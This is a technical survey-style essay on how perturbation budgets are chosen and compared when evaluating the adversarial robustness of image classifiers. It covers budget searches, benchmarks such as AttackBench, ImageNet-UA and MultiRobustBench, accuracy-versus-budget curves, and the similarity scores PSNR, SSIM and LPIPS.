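Naming the attack would still leave some doubt, because implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found this in *AttackBench* when they tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They also found five programming errors.

The budget depends on which standard model is attacked. The undefended RobustBench model classifies no images correctly at L2 0.5, so the rule would give it a budget of 0.5 or less, compared with 0.78 for VGG-16. DENSER still classifies some images correctly at 0.5, so it would need a larger budget. For L∞, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* reports that a small standard CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 60% of images at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Its budget would be close to 4/255, about two thirds of the value for VGG-16.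 The attacks also differed, so architecture may explain only part of these differences.

On the invented curve, a threshold of 2% gives a budget of 5.5/255, 1% gives 6.5/255 and 0.1% gives 9.9/255. Xia and colleagues give no reason for choosing 1%. With a threshold of exactly zero, the budget would depend entirely on the single hardest image.

The budget that the search returns depends on the size of the test set. If the true accuracy at some budget is 1%, a sample of 10,000 images will contain about 100 survivors, give or take 20. The measured accuracy then lies between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and on the invented curve the search returns a budget between 6.3/255 and 6.9/255. With 1,000 images, a common size for attacks that need a lot of computation, there will be about 10 survivors, give or take 6, and the budget could fall anywhere from about 5.8/255 to 8.0/255. With 100 images, measured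 accuracy is below 1% only if there are no survivors, so the budget is the largest distance in the sample.

### When measured accuracy rises with the budget

Bisection relies on accuracy never rising as the budget grows. True robust accuracy never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbed image that a smaller one allows. Measured accuracy may still rise, because an attack with a larger budget takes larger steps and follows a different path, and can fail on an image where it succeeded with a smaller budget.

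In another invented example, a model's measured accuracy under attack is 0.9% at a budget of 5.5/255, 1.3% at 6/255 and 0.8% at 7/255. A binary search between 4/255 and 8/255 tests 6/255 first, gets 1.3% and rules out all smaller budgets. It ends up with a budget between 6/255 and 7/255, although 5.5/255 already meets the target. A scan upwards from zero in small steps would have found 5.5/255. The phrase "binary search increasing from 0" could describe either procedure, and the two are certain to find the same budget only if measured accuracy never rises as the budget grows.

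A change that succeeds at 5.5/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so the true accuracy at 6/255 is at most 0.9%. Evaluators can prevent measured accuracy from rising with the budget by keeping every successful change and counting the image as misclassified at all larger budgets. The FAB paper mentions this as a way to save time when running PGD at several budgets.

### Searching image by image

A different method, suggested by the percentile formula, is to estimate r(x) for each image, sort the distances and take the 99th percentile. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack for estimating such distances. The attack starts from the clean image with a budget of zero and uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. It expands the budget to about that distance and steps towards a misclassification.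 When a step succeeds, the attack shrinks the budget by a small fraction, and if a later step fails, it expands the budget again. These adjustments get smaller over the run, so the changed image settles close to the boundary.

One run of such an attack gives the accuracy at every budget, and accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because each image has only one distance. One run can also be faster than attacking at each budget separately. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the FAB paper reports 31,900 seconds for PGD at five L∞ or L2 budgets and 12,093 seconds for one FAB run covering all five, each with 100 restarts. The distances are only upper bounds on r(x), since the attack may miss a smaller change. Cinà and colleagues tighten these bounds by keeping the smallest distance that any of their attacks found for each image. They then use the largest of these distances as the budget, because it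 is the smallest budget at which the combined attack leaves no correct answers.

Researchers in neural network verification compute lower bounds on r(x) using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within ε alters the model's answer. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), the search for each input starts with the interval from 0 to 0.01, moves the interval upwards while the verifier can prove its upper end safe, and then bisects. It returns the lower end of the final interval, which is the largest budget the verifier proved safe, whereas a search with an attack returns the upper end.

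Some verification researchers use the search to make their test problems hard. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles the budget and then bisects to find values at which the answer is not obvious, with a time limit on each attempt. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) searches between 0/255 and 16/255 for each image and checks how much work each proof takes. These budgets depend on the solver. A weak verifier underestimates r(x) because it fails to prove that some safe budgets are safe, while a weak attack overestimates r(x).

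Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied these per-image budgets in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). Their critical ε is the largest budget at which the model provably keeps its correct answer, and in theory it differs negligibly from r(x). They used complete verifiers, which always reach a correct yes or no given enough time, so the answers can't contradict each other and bisection is safe. To save time, they tested two budgets at once. A proof at the larger budget also settles the smaller one, and an adversarial example at the smaller budget also settles the larger one.

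The search covered 12 standard networks on MNIST digits and 200 possible budgets from 0.001 to 0.399. When two budgets were tested at once, each training image took 11.8 queries on average. Time limits or memory errors left a gap around the critical ε for only 2.6% of the 2,301 combinations of network and image. Testing at a single budget would have hidden a change in the ranking of two networks. At 0.012, one had 100% robust accuracy and the other 93%, but at 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%.

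The rank correlation between two networks' critical values for the same test images averaged only 0.39 (0.55 for training images). An image that is hard to attack in one network is therefore often easier to attack in another, so the images near the 99th percentile may be quite different for a new architecture.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If this held in the tail, researchers could estimate the 99th percentile from a modest sample as e^(μ + 2.33σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln r(x) among correctly classified images. But Bosman and colleagues used at most 100 images per network and data set, so the hardest 1% was a single image, and a good fit to the other 99 is weak evidence about the tail. They also excluded images that the model misclassifies from the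 start, so the formula would need an adjustment to account for them.

Verification can't yet determine the budget for CIFAR-10. With an hour per query, the verifier gave no answer at any budget for 18.9% to 29.8% of the test images on three standard networks. The 99th percentile depends on the hardest 1% of images, which may be among the unsolved ones. An attack would give an upper bound for these, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds could be wide.

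### The 660 tests

After fixing the six budgets, Xia and colleagues combined them with 22 losses and five attack methods, which gives 660 tests per model. The losses are cross-entropy, a margin between the true class and the best wrong class, and versions of both aimed at each of the ten classes. The five methods are one attack on the model itself and four that transfer changed images made on other models. They applied these tests to ordinary adversarial training and four variants of it. The results for ordinary adversarial training, which had 81.8% accuracy on clean images, were:

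| Tests included | Number of tests | Average accuracy per test | Lowest accuracy in one test | Images that survive every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct L∞ attack with cross-entropy | 1 | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| All five L∞ methods with cross-entropy | 5 | 70.1% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| L∞ with all 22 losses | 110 | 77.6% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| L1 added | 220 | 73.2% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| L2 added | 330 | 72.7% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
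| Pixel movements added | 660 | 69.2% | 25.5% | 0.9% |

The last column is much lower than the one beside it because different tests defeat different images. With the L1 tests included, the model keeps at least 41.9% accuracy in every test, but only 3.5% of images survive all 220. This count is fair because an attacker needs only one success per image. The same count can also reverse rankings. Customized adversarial training, a variant that adjusts the labels of attacked training images, had the highest accuracy in its worst single test (30.7%) but the lowest share of images that survived all 660 (0.3%).

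Xia and colleagues argue from the collapse at the L1 step that evaluators should leave the "comfort zone" of a single norm. But this step changes both the norm and the relative size of the budget. The L1 budget is 2.5 times its conventional size, whereas the L∞ budget is only three quarters of its conventional size. Because they tested each defence at only one L1 budget, we can't tell from their results how much of the fall comes from the new norm and how much from the larger budget. At L1 12, the share of surviving images could have been anywhere between 3.5% and 56.5%. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to repeat the L1 tests at several budgets.

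Other results suggest that the new norm alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Croce and Hein tested four networks trained against L∞ changes, not counting a fifth they describe as non-robust. Their full set of L1 attacks reduced accuracy to between 4.9% and 15.1% at an L1 budget of 12, and to between 16.0% and 30.1% at a budget of 8. A strong attack at the conventional budget might therefore have caused most of the fall.

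The same comparison casts doubt on the L1 budget of 30.5. A single run of Croce and Hein's attack left those four networks with between 8.0% and 18.9% accuracy at an L1 budget of 12. The strongest L1 test by Xia and colleagues left 41.9% accuracy at a budget two and a half times as large. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Xia and colleagues' L1 attack was weak. If they also used it in the search, a stronger attack would have defeated VGG-16 with a smaller budget, and 30.5 is too large even by their own rule.

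### Whether the six budgets keep images similar

Xia and colleagues support the claim of similarity with one figure, which shows clean images beside versions attacked under each of the six budgets to illustrate that the allowed sets "do not violate the principle of perceived similarity". They report no experiment with people and don't explain how they chose the pictures.

A figure like this can show that some images within the budgets look similar to the originals, but the claim that B(x, ε) lies inside S(x) is about all of them. An attack searches for images that fool the model, which may not be the ones that look most different to a person. Examples are also weak evidence about typical attacks. Even if ten randomly chosen attacked images all looked similar to the originals, a quarter of all attacked images could still look dissimilar, at 95% confidence.

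The claim is false for some images. An L∞ budget of 0.024 lets an attacker erase a shape, such as the grey bird, that differs from its background by 12 steps or less. An L1 budget of 30.5 lets an attacker draw a white line ten pixels long, nearly a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, across a black area. Some viewers might still call the two pictures similar, but few would miss the line. The search rule doesn't prevent such cases because it doesn't use human judgments of similarity. If the standard model is harder to fool, the rule gives a larger budget, regardless of how the images look.

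This weakens the argument that measured risk understates true risk, which assumes that B(x, ε) lies inside S(x). If B(x, ε) extends outside S(x), the attacker may be able to fool the model on x only with an image that people see as different. This counts as a success for the attacker in R₂ but not in R₁, so E₁ can be negative. Using several allowed sets covers more of the similar images that a single norm misses, but each extra set may also add dissimilar ones. The final 0.9% is a sound upper limit on accuracy against an attacker with these six budgets, but true accuracy against an attacker who has to keep images similar could be higher.

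Three of the four researchers stopped using searched budgets in a second paper that year, *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021), and tested CIFAR-10 models at the conventional 8/255 and 0.5. They also defined B(x, ε) as the "perceptually similar set" of x. This makes the two sets identical, so E₁ drops out of the analysis, and the paper doesn't examine whether the budget keeps images similar.

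## Other accuracy targets, and reporting a range of budgets

Xia and colleagues looked for the budget that brings a standard model below 1% accuracy. Other researchers have chosen a higher target accuracy or attacked defended models, and several report accuracy at many budgets instead of a single one.

### Aiming for half the images

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) compared a new family of attacks with older ones on six models, five of them defended. For each model, they chose the L∞ budget at which the best attack reduced accuracy to roughly 50%. They found attacks easier to compare there than at budgets where accuracy is close to zero or to its level on clean images.

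The invented accuracy curve from the search example shows why. Suppose a weaker attack needs changes 10% larger than the best attack does. At a budget of 0.9/255, the best attack leaves 50% accuracy and the weaker one 53%. At 6.5/255, they leave 1.0% and 1.5%, a gap that is easy to miss.

In terms of the minimum adversarial distance r(x), the 50% rule picks the median, while the 1% rule picks the 99th percentile. A few unusually hard images can't move the median much. Brendel and colleagues set their budgets by hand, though, and the resulting accuracies ranged from 31% to 70%:

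| Model | Data set | L∞ budget | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Defence with a mathematical guarantee | MNIST | 0.15 | 69.5% |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 0.1 | 31.2% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.0015 | 42.5% |
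| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.0006 | 37.0% |

These accuracies can't rank the defences, because the rule pushes them all towards the same value. The defence with a guarantee has the highest accuracy of the three MNIST models, but its budget is less than half that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Any comparison between defences has to use the budgets, which are rough estimates of each model's median distance.

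For the other norms, Brendel and colleagues reported the median distance directly. This distance depends heavily on the attack. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the older C&W attack gave a median L2 distance of 3.24, while Brendel and colleagues' attack gave 1.15. A 50% rule based on C&W would have set the L2 budget almost three times too high.

The rule also doesn't depend on how the images look. A budget of 0.0006 is about 0.15/255, a change too small for an 8-bit image file to store, while 0.33 can turn the black background of an MNIST digit a visible dark grey. The same rule gives such different budgets because one model has no defence and the other has a strong one.

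### Calibrating against defended models

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) needed comparable budgets for attacks measured in different units. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, measures how well a defence resists attacks that its designers did not train it on. Three of its attacks add fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise to a photograph. The other three warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or change pixel values within an L1 budget. The budget numbers are not directly comparable across attacks. For example, a fog size of 128 is about as hard to resist as a snow size of 0.0625.

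To put the attacks on one scale, they measured how accurate a model can be when its designers know the attack in advance. For each attack and size, they trained networks against that attack at several sizes and kept the best accuracy. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. They worked with 100 ImageNet classes, on which an ordinary network reaches about 87% on clean images. Two rules set the range of sizes for each attack:

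- ε_min is the largest size at which a network trained against the attack stays within 3 points of 87%.
- ε_max is the smallest size at which such a network falls below 25%, or at which the images confuse people.

Within this range, they doubled the size repeatedly and measured the ATA each time. They then picked six sizes whose accuracies came closest to those at six L∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 32/255. For Gabor noise, the range runs from 6.25 to 3,200, which gives ten sizes and 210 ways to choose six of them. They took the set with the smallest total difference from the L∞ accuracies:

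| Position | L∞ budget (in 1/255) and ATA | Gabor size and ATA | Fog size and ATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: 84.6% | 6.25: 84.0% | 128: 85.8% |
| 2 | 2: 82.1% | 12.5: 79.8% | 256: 83.8% |
| 3 | 4: 76.2% | 25: 79.8% | 512: 79.0% |
| 4 | 8: 66.9% | 400: 66.2% | 2,048: 68.4% |
| 5 | 16: 40.1% | 800: 44.7% | 4,096: 67.9% |
| 6 | 32: 12.9% | 1,600: 14.6% | 8,192: 64.7% |

The Gabor accuracies differ from the L∞ accuracies by 13.5 points in total. The fog accuracies differ from them by 86.8 points, because networks trained against fog still classify images well under the heaviest fog. Fog and L∞ attacks are therefore comparable at small sizes but not at large ones.

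The rules also don't fully explain the published ranges. A Gabor size of 1,600 already brings accuracy down to 14.6%, so the range should have ended there or earlier, but it continues to 3,200. For fog, snow and L1, the largest sizes leave accuracy at 64.7%, 41.2% and 36.1%, all above the 25% limit. Presumably those three ranges ended because the images began to confuse people, but Kang and colleagues describe no experiment with people and no criterion for confusion. They accept that the larger changes are visible, so their standard is closer to keeping the image's label the same than to making the change unnoticeable.

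### Scoring a model across six sizes

With six sizes for an attack, the score for a model is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six ATA values).

A UAR (Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness) score of 100 would mean that a model's accuracies against an attack add up to the same total as those of networks trained for that attack. For L∞, the six ATA values add up to 362.8. A standard network scored 7.3 against L∞, so its six accuracies add up to about 26.5, an average of 4.4% per budget.

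Because the score is one sum divided by another, small perturbation sizes get more weight. The ATA at 1/255 makes up 23% of the L∞ denominator, and the ATA at 32/255 makes up less than 4%. If nobody can defend against the largest size, including it hardly affects the score.

Kang and colleagues argue for testing a wide range of budgets, using the example of a network trained against L2 changes. At small budgets the network also seemed to resist elastic attacks, which warp the image, but at large budgets this resistance disappeared. They also found that a network with a high L∞ score can be weak against other attacks. When they raised the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average score over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. The best network trained against L2 changes alone averaged 50.7.

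Calibrating against defended models gives much larger budgets than the search on a standard model does. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues raised the accuracy limit from 25% to 40%, because with fewer classes a model gets more answers right by chance. Even so, their largest L∞ budget was 32/255, about five times the 6.1/255 that Xia and colleagues found. It is also above the 27/255 limit set by the distances between CIFAR-10 classes.

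Part of the difference comes from the attack, because Kang and colleagues targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Brendel and colleagues used a budget of 0.06 for targeted attacks and 0.03 for untargeted ones.

The upper limit also depends on how good defences were in 2019. Better training methods would raise the ATA, so reaching 25% accuracy would take a larger perturbation, even though human perception would not have changed. The search on a standard model has the same weakness. Kang and colleagues' clause about confusing images could prevent this, but only if someone measured when people become confused.

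### Nine attacks at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) fixes a range of strengths for each attack in advance instead of setting an accuracy target. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 180 attacks in total. Three types limit changes in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. The other six are an elastic warp, a second attack that moves pixels, a colour shift, two attacks on the JPEG-compressed form, and an attack limited by LPIPS distance.

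| Norm | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Largest ÷ conventional | Largest ÷ searched by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.005 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| L2 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| L1 | 1.5 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Dai and colleagues run a binary search for each image to find the smallest strength at which the model fails. Five attacks per image are enough for each kind of change, whereas testing all 20 strengths would take 20. The results for all images together give the model's accuracy at each strength.

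They give no reason for the ranges. They describe the attacks as imperceptible, but an L∞ budget of 0.1 (25.5/255) lets an attacker erase a shape that differs from its background by 51 brightness steps. Of the 60 budgets across the three norms, 42 exceed the usual values of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

The competitiveness ratio makes results comparable across attacks of different difficulty. It is a model's accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against that attack at the same strength, times 100. A model with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the specialist has 50%. One leaderboard uses the average ratio over all the attacks, and another uses the lowest.

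The ratio corrects a problem with counting only the images that a model classifies correctly under every attack, as Xia and colleagues did with their 660 tests. Dai and colleagues point out that if one attack is so strong that even the best model can only guess, every model's combined accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy adjusts for the attack's difficulty.

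The best average score, 67.76, came from a model trained against L∞, L2 and L1 changes together, which had 88.9% clean accuracy. The best worst-case score, 3.30, came from a model trained against LPIPS attacks, which had 72.5% clean accuracy. Since no specialist's accuracy can exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that the model's accuracy was at most 3.3% under at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing.

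### How much the end of the range decides

A worst-case score can only fall or stay the same when the range grows, because the minimum is taken over more attacks. In an invented example, a model and its specialists all start at 90% accuracy. The model's accuracy halves with every 3/255 of L∞ budget, and the specialists' accuracy halves with every 8/255. At worst, the model's accuracy is 31% of the specialists' if the range ends at 8/255, 10% if it ends at 16/255, and 2.5% if it ends at 25.5/255. The same model's average ratio also falls, from about 59% for a range ending at 8/255 to about 26% for one ending at 25.5/255.

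Dai and colleagues don't report which strength produces each worst-case score, so the effect of the upper limits on the 3.30 is unknown. Some of their other results suggest that the limits don't fully explain it. When they trained further networks against LPIPS attacks, elastic warps largely determined the worst-case scores. Their elastic sizes go up to about 1, and Kang and colleagues' specialist for CIFAR-10 still had 58.2% accuracy at that size, although against targeted attacks. If the two versions of the attack are similar, a model can resist the whole elastic range fairly well, so low scores there reflect a real weakness.

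A more basic flaw in the worst-case ranking is that a program can top it without using the image at all. A program that answers "cat" for every image is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images under any attack, so its ratio is at least 10 everywhere, three times the best score on the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues observed something similar in training, where an untrained network gets about 10% by guessing, even under the worst attack, and its worst-case score then drops quickly as it learns. Very strong attacks make the problem worse, because a specialist may do no better than guess under them, while a useful model that relies on the altered image gets almost every answer wrong.

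### Curves and the area under them

An evaluation with 20 strengths approximates the full curve of accuracy against budget. Cinà and colleagues argue that the usual summaries leave out too much, because accuracy at one budget doesn't show how an attack performs at others, and the median distance doesn't show whether the attack keeps succeeding as the budget grows. If accuracy stays high even at very large budgets, the attack has probably failed because of a programming error or because it doesn't suit the model.

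Their benchmark, AttackBench, uses the area under the curve to score attacks. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner and leaves a smaller area. They stop at ε₀, where the best combination of attacks leaves no correct answers, and compare each attack with that combination:

score = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best combination),

where ρ is the clean accuracy. Suppose that ρ is 90% and ε₀ is 20/255, so that ρε₀ is 18/255. If the areas are 7.2/255 for one attack and 6/255 for the best combination, the attack scores 10.8/12 = 0.90. Now suppose that one very hard image moves ε₀ to 40/255 and barely changes the areas. The same attack scores 28.8/30 = 0.96. A measure that covers every budget can therefore still depend on where the curve ends, and here a single image decides that.

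Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use curves of accuracy against budget to rank defences. They combined attacks that search for the smallest successful change and ran them on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, with 1,000 images per data set and in all four norms. Some curves crossed. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes kept 70.3% accuracy, while Maini and colleagues' network, trained against three norms, kept 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger budgets. On ImageNet, two defences had 54.1% and 45.3% accuracy at L∞ 4/255, and their order also reversed at larger budgets.

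Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets in each norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. But the ImageNet pair was the only one they found under L∞ that swapped order above the standard budget. Many of the smaller shifts could come from curves that cross below the standard budget.

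To avoid choosing a budget, they rank defences by the area under each curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real defence does. This ratio is the Defense Optimality Index. An image x with minimum adversarial distance r(x) adds to the height of the curve from 0 up to r(x) and nothing after that, so the area is the average of r(x) over all images. The imaginary model is the same for every defence, so dividing by its area doesn't change the order. The index therefore ranks defences by their average minimum adversarial distance, as estimated by the attacks.

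This ranking can differ greatly from the one at a single budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes ranked 14th of 20 by accuracy at L2 0.5, with 62.2%, but third by the index. Its advantage lies at budgets above 0.5, so it deserves third place only if those budgets matter.

### When the attack is too short

A weak attack makes an accuracy curve too high, and by more for some networks than for others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 42 pretrained image networks in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They use "budget" to mean the number of attack steps rather than the size of the change, which they fixed at an L2 size of 0.25 in most of their tests. Of the images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly when clean, 60.1% survived a 10-step PGD attack, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. For DINO ViT-S/16, the drop was only 2 points. A curve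 based on 10 steps would therefore be badly wrong for ViT-B/16 but nearly right for DINO ViT-S/16.

The longer attack took 41 hours of computing time for all the networks together, and the shorter one about 2. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for signs in the short attack that a longer one would do much more damage. For each image, they start with the margin M, the gap between the model's output for the true class and its output for the strongest competitor. The gradient at the clean image predicts that an attack within the allowed set can reduce this margin by at most L. A one-step attack actually reduces it by D₁, and an attack with k steps by Dₖ. They define

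λ = M / L, κ = (L − D₁) / L and ρₖ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L,

and the image survives if λ + κ − 1 − ρₖ is above zero. This expression equals (M − Dₖ) / L, the remaining margin in units of the predicted drop.

Suppose M is 3, L is 2, one step reduces the margin by 1, and ten steps reduce it by 2.4. Then λ is 1.5, κ is 0.5 and ρ₁₀ is 0.7, so the image survives with 0.3 to spare. If 200 steps reduce the margin by 3.2, ρ₂₀₀ is 1.1 and the image fails. Only ρ changes with the number of steps. ρ is large when the model's outputs curve so much that the first gradient is a poor guide, and more steps are then likely to reduce the margin further.

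Across the 42 networks, the share of images that survived ten steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006), while the median of ρ₁₀ had a correlation of +0.811. The 11 networks with the largest median ρ₁₀ were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest survival included only 5 of those 17. Evaluators who can run a long attack on only some models could use the median of ρ₁₀ to decide which curves to recompute.

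Huang and colleagues, much like Brendel and colleagues, chose perturbation sizes that would keep survival under the short attack away from the extremes, because otherwise few images could still be lost. For L∞, they used 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the conventional CIFAR-10 size. They also compared five L2 sizes from 0.10 to 0.40. In nine of the ten pairs, ρ at the smaller size had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the number of images lost at the larger one. The comparison between 0.30 and 0.40 was less informative because most networks had already failed.

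### Where a curve should stop

Publishing a curve of accuracy against budget removes the need to agree on one budget in advance. Readers can see whether the more accurate of two defences changes with the budget, and look up the accuracy at whatever budget they consider appropriate. However, ranking defences requires a single number for each, and that number depends on the range of budgets it covers.

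In a hypothetical example, model A fails at 2/255 on half of the images and at 30/255 on the other half, while model B fails at 12/255 on every image. The average distance is 16/255 for A and 12/255 for B, so A ranks first by the area under the full curve. If the curve stops at 16/255, the areas are 9/255 for A and 12/255 for B, so B ranks first. A overtakes B only when the end point passes 22/255. If people can no longer recognize the images at 20/255, A's lead on the full curve comes entirely from perturbed images that should not count.

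The existing methods stop in very different places:

| Source | What ends the range | Largest L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Specialists fall below 40% accuracy | 32/255 |
| Dai and colleagues | A limit fixed in advance | 25.5/255 |
| Cinà and colleagues | The best combination of attacks leaves no correct answers | Varies by model |
| Scionis and colleagues | The imaginary best defence has no correct answers left | Varies with the defences compared |

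The last two end points move outwards as defences improve, and neither is related to what people see. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes. They advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their purpose, which means practitioners still have to choose a budget.

A curve also doesn't settle how to compare norms. An area of 0.05 under an L∞ curve and one of 1.0 under an L2 curve are averages in different units. Matching accuracies, as Kang and colleagues do, makes two attacks equally hard for models, but one may still change the image far more than the other. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* compared attacks by asking people what they noticed, and similar measurements could set an end point for each norm's curve. If evaluators published the distance they found for each image,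 others could apply such an end point later without rerunning the attacks.

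## What computed similarity scores say about budgets in different norms

The end point of an accuracy curve should depend on how the images look, and the easiest way to estimate that is to compute a common similarity score such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Each gives a single number for a clean image and its attacked version, whichever norm limits the attacker, so researchers use these scores to compare budgets in different units.

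### PSNR

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average squared change. To compute it, subtract one image from the other, square each difference and take the mean over all d values. This gives the mean squared error (MSE). With values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE) = 10 log₁₀(d / ‖δ‖₂²),

in decibels (dB). A higher score means a smaller change, and 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error.

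If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the conventional L∞ budget, the MSE is (8/255)² = 0.00098 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. A change with an L2 size of 0.5, the conventional L2 budget, on a CIFAR-10 image has an MSE of 0.25 / 3,072 = 0.000081 and a PSNR of 40.9 dB. The L∞ budget therefore allows twelve times as much squared error as the L2 budget. The budgets that Xia and colleagues searched for are closer together, at 32.4 dB for L∞ 0.024 and 37.0 dB for L2 0.78, so their L∞ budget allows about three times as much squared error as their L2 budget.

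PSNR depends on the change only through its L2 size, so every change of L2 size 0.5 scores 40.9 dB, however the attacker distributes it. With an L1 budget of 12, the score depends on how the attacker distributes the change. It is 48.2 dB if the change is spread evenly across the image, but 24.1 dB if the change moves twelve values across their full range.

### SSIM

SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two patches. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, gives the formula in an article on whether such scores can compare attacks:

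SSIM = (2·μx·μy + C₁)(2·σxy + C₂) / ((μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)).

Here μx and μy are the mean values of the patches, σx² and σy² their variances, and σxy their covariance, which is high when both patches are bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

Take the earlier grey bird (brightness 128) against the sky (112), each filling half of a patch. The attacker changes every value by 8, so the PSNR is always 30.1 dB, but with the usual constants SSIM depends on the direction of the changes:

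| Change | Bird and sky afterwards | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten everything | 136 and 120 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Brighten the bird, darken the sky | 136 and 104 | 30.1 dB | 0.83 |
| Darken the bird, brighten the sky | 120 and 120 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |

The change that erases the bird has the lowest SSIM score. For a whole image, programs usually compute SSIM in many small windows and average the results.

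### LPIPS

Computing LPIPS takes five steps:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify images, such as AlexNet or VGG.
2. Record the activations at several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one for each feature the network detects.
3. Scale every list to length 1.
4. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight for that feature, and take the squared length of the result.
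5. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula,

LPIPS = Σ over layers l of [ average over positions p of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(p) − bₗ(p)) ‖₂² ],

where aₗ(p) and bₗ(p) are the scaled lists, wₗ holds the weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Identical images score 0. Suppose that one position has activations (3, 4) in the clean image and (4, 3) in the attacked one. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared length of the difference is 0.08. If the other 15 positions in the layer are unchanged, the layer adds 0.08 / 16 = 0.005 to the score.

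LPIPS uses weights fitted to human choices. People saw a reference image with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the reference.

### Scores for the three conventional budgets

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, computed these scores for attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used the conventional budgets, with 0.03 (7.7/255) in L∞. The model was a 2021 RobustBench entry by Rebuffi and colleagues, adversarially trained against L∞ changes. The scores cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and the accuracies that Tran and colleagues report imply the numbers in the last column:

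| PGD attack, 20 steps | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 12 | 30.2 dB | 0.944 | 0.0080 | about 517 |
| L2 0.5 | 40.9 dB | 0.993 | 0.0010 | about 180 |
| L∞ 0.03 | 31.3 dB | 0.956 | 0.0076 | about 208 |

The L2 changes are much smaller than the others on all three scores, so the scores don't support the idea that budgets used together are equally visible. The L2 budget allows about a tenth as much squared error as the other budgets, and LPIPS is seven to eight times lower for the L2 changes. Their PSNR of 40.9 dB equals the value calculated above from the budget alone, so the attack used its whole budget. The pattern was nearly the same when Tran and colleagues attacked a network trained with Maini and colleagues' method to resist attacks in all three norms.

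The L1 and L∞ attacks have similar scores, but their changes probably don't look alike. Tran and colleagues, who judged the images themselves rather than running a study with other viewers, describe the L1 changes as obvious, with odd-coloured pixels scattered over the picture. The scores are consistent with that description. A PSNR of 30.2 dB corresponds to an L2 size of 1.7, which an attacker with an L1 budget of 12 could reach by changing 49 of the 3,072 values by about 62/255 each, whereas the L∞ attack changes most values by less than 8/255.

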